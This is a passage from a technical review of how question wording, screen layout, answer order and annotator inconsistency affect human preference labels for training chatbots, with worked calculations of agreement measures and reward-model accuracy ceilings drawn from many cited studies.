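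The agreement figures aren't directly comparable either. Du measures agreement on slider ratings by how far apart annotators' settings are, so two people who favour different answers can still count as partly agreeing. The printed formula also halves the average distance, because it counts each pair of annotators once but divides by twice the number of pairs. If Du calculated the slider result that way, the corrected figure would be about 0.58, below the figure for binary choices.

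## How do wording, order and instructions change the answers?

People can label the same material differently when only the question or the screen design changes. In one large experiment with yes/no labels, the share of yes answers differed by about 7 percentage points between screen designs. Paired choices avoid some of these effects, but annotators may favour whichever answer appears in a particular position. The few measurements on people suggest this bias is small, but it is often large when language models act as judges.

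### Effects known from surveys

Survey researchers have found for decades that small changes to a question change people's answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. People are usually more willing to refuse permission than to impose a ban, even though anyone who wouldn't allow the advertisements should also want to forbid them.

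A developer might therefore get more objections to the same chatbot answer by asking "Should the chatbot be allowed to say this?" than "Should the chatbot be forbidden to say this?" In the threshold model, the wording changes the threshold but not the answer's score. Kern and colleagues add that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording than factual questions, which is another reason to ask about a concrete criterion where one exists.

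Some people also tend to say yes whatever the question. Suppose 60% of answers are accurate, and an annotator says yes automatically 10% of the time and judges correctly otherwise. The annotator will say yes to "Is this answer accurate?" for 64% of answers. The same annotator will say yes to "Is this answer inaccurate?" for 46%, which implies that 54% are accurate. A developer who uses each wording half the time gets an average of 59%. Paired choices avoid this problem unless they are phrased as yes/no questions, such as "Is A better than B?"

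A habit of answering yes can look like a preference for one position. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) asked language models yes/no questions about pairs of sentences, then swapped the sentences and asked again. One model said yes to nearly every item, so its answers seemed to depend on which sentence came first.

The order of questions matters too. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which annotators labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language on separate screens. Annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share they labelled offensive hardly changed. Labels for a chatbot answer could likewise depend on whether annotators judge its safety or its helpfulness first.

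Earlier items can also shift a person's standards. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective ones in a row. Similarly, an annotator might give a mediocre chatbot answer a thumbs up after seeing several bad ones.

Finally, people try to save effort. Survey researchers use the term *satisficing* for picking an acceptable option without weighing the others. In preference labeling, an annotator who does this could choose "slightly better" many times in a row or habitually choose the longer answer. Some annotators may pick a side without having an opinion about the pair, a problem that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) addresses. People will also give wrong answers to shorten a survey. If a thumbs down opens a form asking for reasons and a thumbs up doesn't, some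 annotators will probably stop giving thumbs down.

### The same tweets on five screens

Kern and colleagues tested whether screen design affects both the labels and the model trained on them. They recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five designs. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. Each tweet got three sets of labels per design.

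| Screen design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

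Annotators applied both labels least often on the single screen. They may have ticked one box and moved on, or drawn a sharper line between the two categories because they saw them together. The study can't separate these explanations. The hate speech button always came first on that screen, and the researchers say they should have tested the reverse order. In designs D and E, annotators applied each label less often when they assigned it in their second pass through the tweets. The researchers suspect fatigue but didn't test for it.

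They then trained BERT, a small language model, on each design's labels and tested it on 750 other tweets with labels from all five designs. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the yes and no cases, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The models trained on single-screen labels did worst on offensive language. Models did no better on labels from their own design than on labels from the others.

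The models' predictions also differed, with Krippendorff's alpha between designs ranging from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. The annotators' majority labels agreed less, especially on hate speech, where alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. Training seems to have removed some of the differences. But these figures don't isolate the effect of the screens, because two groups of annotators would also disagree if they used identical screens, and the study didn't measure how much. The label rates are firmer evidence, since the researchers' tests account for each person labelling many tweets.

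Kern and colleagues studied classification, so their results apply to yes/no labels but not directly to choices between two answers. A developer would see the same rise, from 51.6% to 59.0%, if every annotator's threshold fell by about 0.3 or slightly more. This would do little harm if annotators judged all answers on the same screen. But if a developer redesigned the screen between two versions of a chatbot, the second version could seem better or worse just because of the redesign. The tick boxes used to collect labels for PrincipleBench resemble design A, so the labels may omit some faults.

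*Activating the Annotator* (2026) tested an extra step that drew on people's lived experience before they rated harm. The 60 people who did this step gave an average rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 from the 44 who didn't. Ratings were also higher with the step among people without the relevant experience (3.08 against 2.68). The higher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. Labels for the same item also varied more with the step, so it may have brought out differences of opinion that didn't show up in the plain task.

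### Position effects in paired choices

A shift in an annotator's threshold for saying "yes" doesn't affect a paired choice, but a preference for one position does. People may think the position means something. A programmer in *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of a code-writing assistant, assumed that the tool ranked its suggestions with the best at the top.

People may also accept the first suitable answer they see without properly reading the other. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes an editor extension that shows programmers two code completions, one above the other, in random order. Because of this possible bias, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses only the records in which the programmer accepted the second completion. This filter also discards every careful choice of the first completion. The second completion always wins in the remaining data, so a judge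 that always picks the second would get a perfect score unless the researchers reshuffled the pairs.

The direction of order bias varies. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), crowd workers who saw two answers were more likely to choose the last one. When the page also showed the answers' scores, they chose the top one 58% of the time.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the combined labels favoured the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The helpfulness ratings of the individual answers also favoured the second, by 39.3% to 33.9%, so the difference may not be a position effect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, which would justify the preference.

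Showing the same pair again with the sides swapped is a more direct test. Researchers did this with 10% of the pairs in *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages. Human judgements were consistent more than 90% of the time on average, so position probably decided fewer than one choice in ten. Order can affect language models' choices much more. In the 27 sets of model choices that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses, order decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%.

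Even when developers randomise the sides, which removes the average bias, the choices that position decided stay in the data as random votes. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) gives the example of a language model that picks the first text 80% of the time and follows its real preference in the other 20%. If it really prefers one kind of text 90% of the time, the measured preference is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

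In the Bradley–Terry model, this shrinks a reward gap of 2.2 to 0.3.

Position seems to affect people's choices much less. If it decides 10% of choices, a true preference of 73% appears as 71%, the same effect as the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assume. When two answers are close, a developer then needs about 1/0.9², or 1.23, times as many labels to detect the difference with the same confidence. If position decides 40% of choices, the developer needs about 2.8 times as many.

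### Changing how annotators judge on purpose

Developers can also choose wording and instructions to get people to answer the way the training method assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a game in which a vehicle drives across a grid. The vehicle loses points for moving, gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination, and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Annotators learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

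People can sensibly compare the paths by *partial return* or by *regret*. Partial return, the usual assumption in RLHF, is the total number of points earned along each path. Regret is how far the moves fall short of the best ones available. A vehicle that collects a coin while driving away from its destination does well on partial return but badly on regret.

The researchers first showed one of these two figures beside each path. Each display moved people's choices towards the measure it showed, compared with a group that saw neither. This was only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate the figures wouldn't need the labels.

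The researchers then taught one group of ten people to calculate partial return and another to calculate regret. Each group's choices moved towards the measure it had learned. When new groups learned the same methods and then judged a different game, only the partial-return training had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out, but untrained people's choices were also already fairly close to regret, which left less room for change.

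Finally, the researchers changed only the question, with nine people per wording. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", the question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage choices based on regret, had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleports, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where each path would probably lead, but it moved their choices significantly towards regret instead.

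These wording results are fragile. The researchers removed 33 of the 60 people in the main wording experiment for failing checks of attention or understanding. Their test compares up to 450 individual choices per wording, all from only nine people. Rewording the question in the main experiment produced better reward models, but training people to count points produced worse ones, although the paper concludes that all the training methods helped.

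Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the two measures mostly match when a chatbot gives a single answer, so the method would matter more for long conversations or tasks with many steps.

They argue that such training changes how people express their values but not the values themselves, and that the labels become easier to learn from because they fit the algorithm's assumptions. This is convincing in the game, where everyone knows the scoring rules, but chatbot annotators have no such rules. If a developer trains them to prefer short answers, their labels may agree more, but the reward model will learn the developer's preference.

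Instructions can also change the answers. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) tells annotators to ignore safety and moral responsibility when they rate helpfulness. This makes the label's meaning clear, but the label no longer shows whether the annotator thinks the chatbot should have given the answer. Such an instruction is reasonable if the developer is open about setting the standard, but misleading if the developer claims to be learning what people want. Outsiders often can't tell which of these the developer is doing. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who analyse RLHF as both a survey and a form of content moderation, conclude that developers disclose too little for others to evaluate these systems properly.

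Telling annotators about the model they are training is a milder kind of influence. This can matter because a fast route along a cliff is a good choice only for a car that can drive it safely. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people a simulated self-driving car either driving well or crashing, then asked them to compare fast and cautious driving. People who saw the crash favoured caution slightly more than people who saw the car drive well, but neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. Dandekar and colleagues consider such videos legitimate if they represent the model's behaviour fairly, and manipulative if they hide its failures.

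### Rewriting a poor question

Suppose a researcher shows annotators two answers to a question about medicines and asks, "Do you agree that the first answer is accurate and helpful?" A better yes/no question is "Does this answer contain a factual error?", with the options "yes", "no" and "can't tell". A better paired question is "Which answer would be more useful to the person who asked?", with the options "left", "right", "about equal" and "can't judge".

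| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Remove "Do you agree" | It invites a yes. Giving half the annotators "Is everything in this answer correct?" would offset most of any remaining tendency to agree. |
| Ask about accuracy and usefulness separately | A "no" to the original could refer to either. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors had little effect on overall ratings. |
| Require a yes or no for each criterion | Kern and colleagues got the fewest labels when annotators ticked all that applied. |
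| Keep one layout and vary the order of the questions | Label rates in the tweet experiments changed with both. |
| Randomise the sides and record them | This stops position from favouring one answer on average and lets the developer measure its effect. |
| Say "useful to the person who asked" | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that wording can change what people judge, though the effect was small and sometimes unintended, so this phrase needs a trial first. |
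| Add "can't tell" and "can't judge" | Annotators who can't check a medical claim don't have to guess or call a tie. |

If an answer explains the medicine clearly but gets the dose wrong, annotators would now say "yes", it contains an error, but they might still prefer it in the paired choice.

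## How is annotator consistency measured, and how consistent are people?

In recent studies, two people comparing the same pair of chatbot answers gave the same verdict roughly 60% to 70% of the time. One person's choices may not be much more consistent. In a small test from October 2026, people repeated 68% of their choices after three days. The highest accuracy a reward model can reach can be much higher than the agreement rate, although papers sometimes treat the two as equal.

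Researchers can check consistency in several ways, and each detects different problems. For example, a group of annotators might compare pairs of answers shown in random left–right order, with all but three of them agreeing on every pair. Of those three, one clicks at random, one always picks the answer on the left, and one firmly prefers whichever answer the rest reject.

| Check | Clicks at random | Always picks left | Firm but opposite tastes |
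|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the other annotators | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Repeats the choice, same sides | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeats the choice, sides swapped | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Makes circular choices among three answers | 25% | 25% | 0% |

An annotator whose tastes are the opposite of everyone else's scores lowest on agreement with others, even when their own answers are perfectly consistent. None of these checks measures whether a judgement is sound.

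### Agreement between annotators

The *agreement rate* is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Some of those matches are luck, so researchers often report *kappa* as well:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

A is the observed agreement rate, and C is the rate expected by chance, given how often annotators use each label. Kappa is negative when annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

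Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected an unusually large set of expert comparisons. AI systems wrote long research reports on questions in law, business, science and other fields. Three experts, from a pool of 16 with at least a master's degree, independently chose the better report in each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. With 50% agreement expected by chance, kappa is

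(0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428.

The experts' agreement was therefore about 43% of the way from coin flips to perfect agreement. Lv and colleagues call this "moderate", following a common scale, but *Semi-Automatic Acquisition of Domain-Specific Translation Lexicons*, a 1997 paper on bilingual dictionaries, cites a stricter rule of thumb that requires a kappa of at least 0.67 for even tentative conclusions.

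The choice of pairs also affects agreement. Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious errors and kept the two best for each question, because a model learns more from pairs of similar quality. The same experts would presumably have agreed more often if each pair had contained one good report and one bad one. Agreement also varied by topic, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

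Ratings need different measures, because two people can give similar scores without giving the same one. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of translation quality, uses the average difference between two scores for the same text, both for one annotator judging twice and for two annotators. Correlation is a poor substitute because it ignores whether one person scores everything higher than another. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated text from eight systems, and the correlations between them were 0.17 to 0.18, which the researchers first reported as low but positive agreement. But the annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and Krippendorff's alpha, which counts such differences, was only 0.014.

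The better measure depends on how the developer will use the ratings. If the developer turns each annotator's ratings into winners and losers, constant differences in strictness cancel out, so alpha understates how consistent the annotators are. Those differences can change the labels if the developer turns the ratings into yes/no labels instead, and correlation doesn't measure them.

A tie option creates a similar difficulty for paired choices. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some annotators never called a tie and one did so for about a quarter of pairs. Those who called more ties agreed less with the group's ranking. The researchers suggest that frequent ties hide real differences in quality, but annotators may also differ in what they count as a tie.

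### When kappa is zero despite near-perfect agreement

Kappa can give odd results when almost every label is the same, as often happens with yes/no questions. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether chatbots apply a remembered preference, such as a user's taste in coffee, in the right situations. Each item pairs a situation where the preference should guide the answer with one where it shouldn't. Two annotators checked 200 of these pairs.

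| Question | Judgements | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the preference guide the answer here? | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is this reply acceptable? | 1,580 | 87.72% | 0.728 |
| Do the two situations form a properly controlled pair? | 200 | 99.5% | 0 |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | Undefined |

On the question about controlled pairs, one annotator accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. The agreement expected by chance is 1 × 0.995 + 0 × 0.005, or 99.5%. The observed agreement is the same, so kappa is zero. When both annotators said yes to everything, the expected agreement was 100%, so the formula for kappa divides zero by zero. The first question has almost the same agreement rate but a kappa near 1, because about half the correct answers were no.

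*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) describes the same effect for a tag that two annotators rarely used. They agreed 98.99% of the time on whether it applied, but their kappa was nearly zero.

A low kappa can still be a useful warning. When the PairPref annotators judged whether requests were natural and answerable, they agreed that nearly all were, but one rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with none in common. This would matter a great deal to a developer trying to find the few bad answers in a large set. The case of 200 and 199 acceptances is much less informative, because it contains only one rejection. Readers can tell these cases apart if a paper reports how many items each annotator rejected and how many of those both rejected.

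Lopsided labels also make it harder to compare question formats. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, asked five annotators whether each chatbot reply was a reasonable way to continue a conversation. They chose this yes/no question after trying paired choices in pilot studies, where annotators struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another. They concluded that forcing a comparison would lower agreement.

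This is rare direct evidence in favour of yes/no labels, but most of the replies were reasonable, so annotators would often agree by chance. Two annotators who each said yes to a random 90% of replies would agree 82% of the time. If the pilots were compared on raw agreement, chance agreement alone could explain the advantage of yes/no labels. In the full dataset, which also includes ratings of content and style, average kappa was 0.33, and all five annotators agreed on about a quarter of items.

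Five annotators all agree much less often than two do. If each annotator independently picks the usual answer 80% of the time, two agree on 68% of pairs, three all agree on 52%, and five all agree on 33%.

### Asking the same person again

Test–retest agreement separates people who change their minds from people who hold different opinions, which agreement between annotators can't do.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test on chatbot answers. People compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them rejudged some of the pairs without seeing their earlier choices. The intervals in the table treat every choice as independent.

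| First judgement | Picked the same answer again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person contributed several choices and one very inconsistent person could lower the total noticeably. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences has a margin of error of about 22 points. People may repeat strong preferences more often, but this test doesn't establish it. The researchers still relied on the difference when they left the "slightly better" labels out of their model tests.

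Some of the changes may not have been reversals, because the second time people could also choose "about the same", which counted as a failure to repeat the first choice. Even so, 68% is low for people judging answers to their own questions, especially since the researchers had used a language model to select pairs with substantial differences.

If the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study were about as inconsistent as these ten people, changing the question explains little of the mismatch between the students' ratings and choices. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different material and treated ties differently.

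Agreement was similar in an older set of repeated judgements. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, includes two rounds of human paired choices on 100 prompts in each of five languages. The rounds matched on 57% of prompts in Serbian, 77% in Russian and 67.4% on average, with an average kappa of 0.38. The mismatches may reflect differences between annotators as well as changes of mind.

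The Aya results also show that changes in individual judgments can cancel out in the overall win rate. In Serbian, where the two rounds matched least, Aya won 32.5% of comparisons in the first round and 33% in the second. In French, the rounds matched on 65% of prompts, yet Aya's win rate fell from 72% to 58%. A developer comparing the two models would have reached the same conclusion from both Serbian rounds but seen a much smaller lead in the second French round.

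In PARIKSHA, choices matched more than 90% of the time when pairs were repeated with the sides swapped. The difference from 68% could come from easier pairs, different annotators or a shorter wait. Researchers can't tell from swapped repeats alone whether an annotator tends to favor one side or simply changed their mind, so the cleanest design repeats some pairs in the same order and swaps others. If 90% of choices match when the order stays the same but only 80% match when it is swapped, position is probably responsible for the difference.

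*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency within and between people. Eight annotators rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs a second time, with the sides swapped and at least 12 other items in between. Out of 24 repeats, they gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 19 times for meaning and 18 times for form, which covers layout and writing style. No rating changed by more than one point.

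Two annotators differed by more than one point in 16% to 22% of comparisons, so people agreed with themselves more than with each other. But annotators may have remembered their first ratings, and judging similarity is a different task from choosing the better answer. Comparing self-agreement with agreement between annotators on preference questions, repeated after several days, would show how much disagreement comes from lasting differences in opinion.

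Researchers can also compare a person's answers to similar prompts, as some have done with PRISM, but the person may have good reason to answer them differently.

### Circular choices

An annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has made a *circular choice*. No set of scores can fit all three labels, because A would have to score higher than itself. Researchers can find circular choices without asking any question twice, so annotators can't look consistent by repeating answers they remember.

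In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a quick way to count circular triads, which are groups of three answers with circular choices. Suppose an annotator compares every pair among n answers without ties, and let w be the number of comparisons an answer wins. Then

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all answers.

The first term counts every group of three. The second term counts the groups without a circle, because each of those has exactly one answer that beats the other two.

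Five answers give ten comparisons and ten groups of three. A group is a circle if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In every other group, one answer beats both of the others. If the answers win 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, the number of groups with such a winner is 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 10, so there are no circles. If they win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, the number is 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7, which leaves three circles. The maximum is five. Kendall and Babington Smith's *coefficient of consistency* is 1 minus the number of circles divided by that maximum, or 0.4 in the second example. Random clicking produces 2.5 circles on average.

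A careful annotator can still choose in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if three answers score 2, 1 and 0, independent choices form a circle about 13% of the time. Circles are equally likely in both directions under the model, at 6.4% each for these scores. If annotators' circles ran mainly in one direction, a single score per answer couldn't explain their choices. They might, for instance, be comparing A with B on accuracy but C with A on tone.

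Researchers should count circular preferences separately for each annotator, because a group's majority choices can form a circle even when no individual's choices do. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A.

The data format often rules out checking for circular choices. The check needs at least three answers to the same prompt, and some datasets have only two. InstructGPT's contractors ranked the answers, and a ranking can't contain a circle even if the person would have made circular choices when shown the pairs separately. The same is true of ratings.

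### Is the agreement rate a ceiling on accuracy?

Lv and colleagues call their experts' 71.4% agreement rate a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. Their best model predicted 65.68% of preferences on held-out pairs, and they take this as evidence that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. But the agreement rate measures how often one fallible person agrees with another, and a model that learned what most people would say could exceed it.

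Suppose each annotator independently picks the usual answer, meaning the one most annotators would pick, with probability p. Two annotators match if both pick it or both pick the other one:

A = p² + (1 − p)².

If p, the chance of giving the usual answer, is 80%, two answers match 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04). A model that always predicted the usual answer would match a single annotator's label 80% of the time, well above the agreement rate. Assuming every change in the October 2026 test was a reversal, its 68% agreement rate means people gave their own usual answer about 80% of the time.

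This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. In general p varies, and the best possible accuracy on a single annotator's label is the average of p across pairs. That average can't be lower than A, because p is at least 50% by definition and

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1),

which is never negative in that range. The average also can't be higher than the value for equally hard pairs, because variation in p raises agreement for a given average. The best possible accuracy therefore lies between

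A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

For an agreement rate of 71.4%, the true ceiling is between 71% and 83%. It equals the agreement rate only in the extreme case where annotators are unanimous on 43% of pairs and evenly split on the other 57%.

Lv and colleagues, however, scored their model against the majority vote on each pair rather than single labels. Majority voting makes the labels steadier and can further raise the best possible accuracy. If each of three experts picks the usual answer with probability p, the majority does so with probability 3p² − 2p³. The table gives the best possible accuracy for three mixtures of pairs that each produce an agreement rate of about 71.4%.

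| Mixture of pairs | One expert's label | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 43% unanimous, 57% evenly split | 71% | 71% |
| Half split 95 to 5, half split 61 to 39 | 78% | 83% |
| All split 83 to 17 | 83% | 92% |

The model's 65.68% could therefore be 6 points below the ceiling or 26 points below it. The gap is probably somewhere in between, since some pairs are bound to be harder than others. In the study, all three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, but this doesn't narrow the range, because with three labels per pair, the share of unanimous pairs follows directly from the agreement rate. It would take at least four labels per pair to start telling the mixtures apart.

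In the memory study, too, a reward model's accuracy could be higher than the rate at which people repeated their choices. People repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices, which by the same formula allows an accuracy of up to 85%, or more if some of the changes were to "about the same". The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices, so it may not have reached the limit.

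The ceilings of 71% to 83% apply to a model that isn't given the identity of the expert whose label it is predicting. If experts disagree because their tastes are different but stable, a model given that identity could do better, and its limit would depend on how often each expert repeats their own choice. Lv and colleagues' agreement rate doesn't measure this, because it compares different experts rather than the same expert on two occasions.

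## Does an inconsistent answer mean error, indifference or no preference at all?

An inconsistent answer can mean error, indifference or no preference at all, and a single label doesn't show which. One recent paper argues that many preference labels record no preference at all. In its data, some annotators score the same answer very differently, but the data don't show how often this happens. Many of the clearest cases are also greetings and simple facts rather than questions about values. When annotators disagree, asking the same people again can show whether each has a firm view.

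### The argument that some labels aren't preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions behind RLHF: that annotators have preferences about the answers they judge, that the labelling task captures those preferences, and that combining the labels recovers the right signal when people disagree. Other researchers have mostly questioned the third, objecting for example that majority votes erase minority views. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two, and argue that developers should check whether labels are preferences before deciding how to combine them.

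In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have no stable opinion. Researchers call answers given without a stable opinion *non-attitudes*, and people may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. A "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" can therefore lead to different choices, although they mean the same thing. Such a *constructed preference* reveals something about what the person cares about, but it may change with how the question is asked.

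Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four categories.

| Category | What the annotator does | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | Discard the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the label cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | Misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | Fix the task or screen annotators |
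| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, which may not be fully settled | Train on the label |

A genuine preference should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded, fit the person's related views, and predict their actual choices. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many choices between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer probably meet this standard. They expect more problems with value judgements, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

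It's hard to dispute that developers should check for non-attitudes. How much the problem matters depends on how common they are.

### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence comes from numerical ratings rather than yes/no labels or paired choices. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a slider from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to similar items and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 from PluriHarms (36%).

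Neither figure reliably measures how often people contradict themselves. For PRISM, an appendix reports a different figure, 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (55%), at what appears to be the same similarity threshold, with no explanation for the difference. For the other figure, the prompts or the answers differed in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, so some of the differences in score may have been justified.

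PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of those pairs, which supply 392 of the comparisons, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful. In one of these pairs, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Someone who rated the second prompt 20 points higher would count as inconsistent. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

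Even these pairs may not be fully equivalent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Annotators as a group also rated the first request 15 points higher, perhaps because maximising power sounds more like ordinary engineering. Two questions about finding weaknesses in an app give better evidence of individual inconsistency, because their average scores were almost the same (48 and 49), yet 22% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart.

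To study what causes inconsistency, the researchers examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points. Because they selected only cases with differences this large, the results show what kinds of inconsistency occur but not how often. The researchers classed 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator had scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, a reply that could seem balanced or evasive.

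All 25 non-attitudes in the PRISM cases involved either generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, or factual questions. None involved a question about values, where the paper's concern is greatest. This is partly because the researchers used the label when they saw no plausible basis for a preference. In PluriHarms, the researchers did interpret 31 ratings as non-attitudes because someone had rated the apparently milder prompt at least 15 points more harmful, but those ratings could also be slips.

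The "no preference" label also fits factual questions poorly. One annotator scored the same correct explanation 89 one time and 15 another. It explained whether people can bury a geocache, a container hidden for others to find. Most people want correct answers to factual questions, so the 15 looks more like a mistake than a lack of preference.

Some of these "repeats" may not have happened at different times. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, explain that after the first turn of a conversation, people scored two replies from the same model together, and the replies could be identical. In one of the 44 cases, a user thanked the chatbot for its advice and gave 100 and 50 to identical replies about investing. This user probably didn't send the same thanks in two conversations and get the same detailed reply both times. Someone who sees two identical replies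 may score them differently because they think they should pick a winner, or may move only one slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples printed in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which could be an untouched slider if it started in the middle.

Kirk and colleagues had already checked for this kind of noise and found much less of it. In 44 other cases, the same person scored identical answers, usually from two related models. The two scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. These cases weren't selected for inconsistency, but most people saw the answers together, which makes it easy to score them the same.

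Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this test, they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, which the researchers take as evidence that inconsistency makes harm ratings more permissive.

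But this measure can penalise careful judgement. Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a good annotator's ratings should vary within a theme. Someone who rates five increasingly serious privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 would look less consistent than someone who rates all five 90 and has the same overall spread of ratings. Strict annotators may also look consistent just because their ratings of harmful themes bunch near 100.

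The 18.6% figure is also doubtful. According to the appendix, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from. Removing a random half would also change some verdicts, because each simulated vote used only five annotators and Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

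Inconsistent ratings don't always produce inconsistent labels in other formats. Scores of 87 and 54 for the reply about Kanye West would both become a thumbs up if the rater's threshold were 50. In a paired choice, the difference would affect the label only if it changed which answer scored higher.

### Could ordinary noise explain it?

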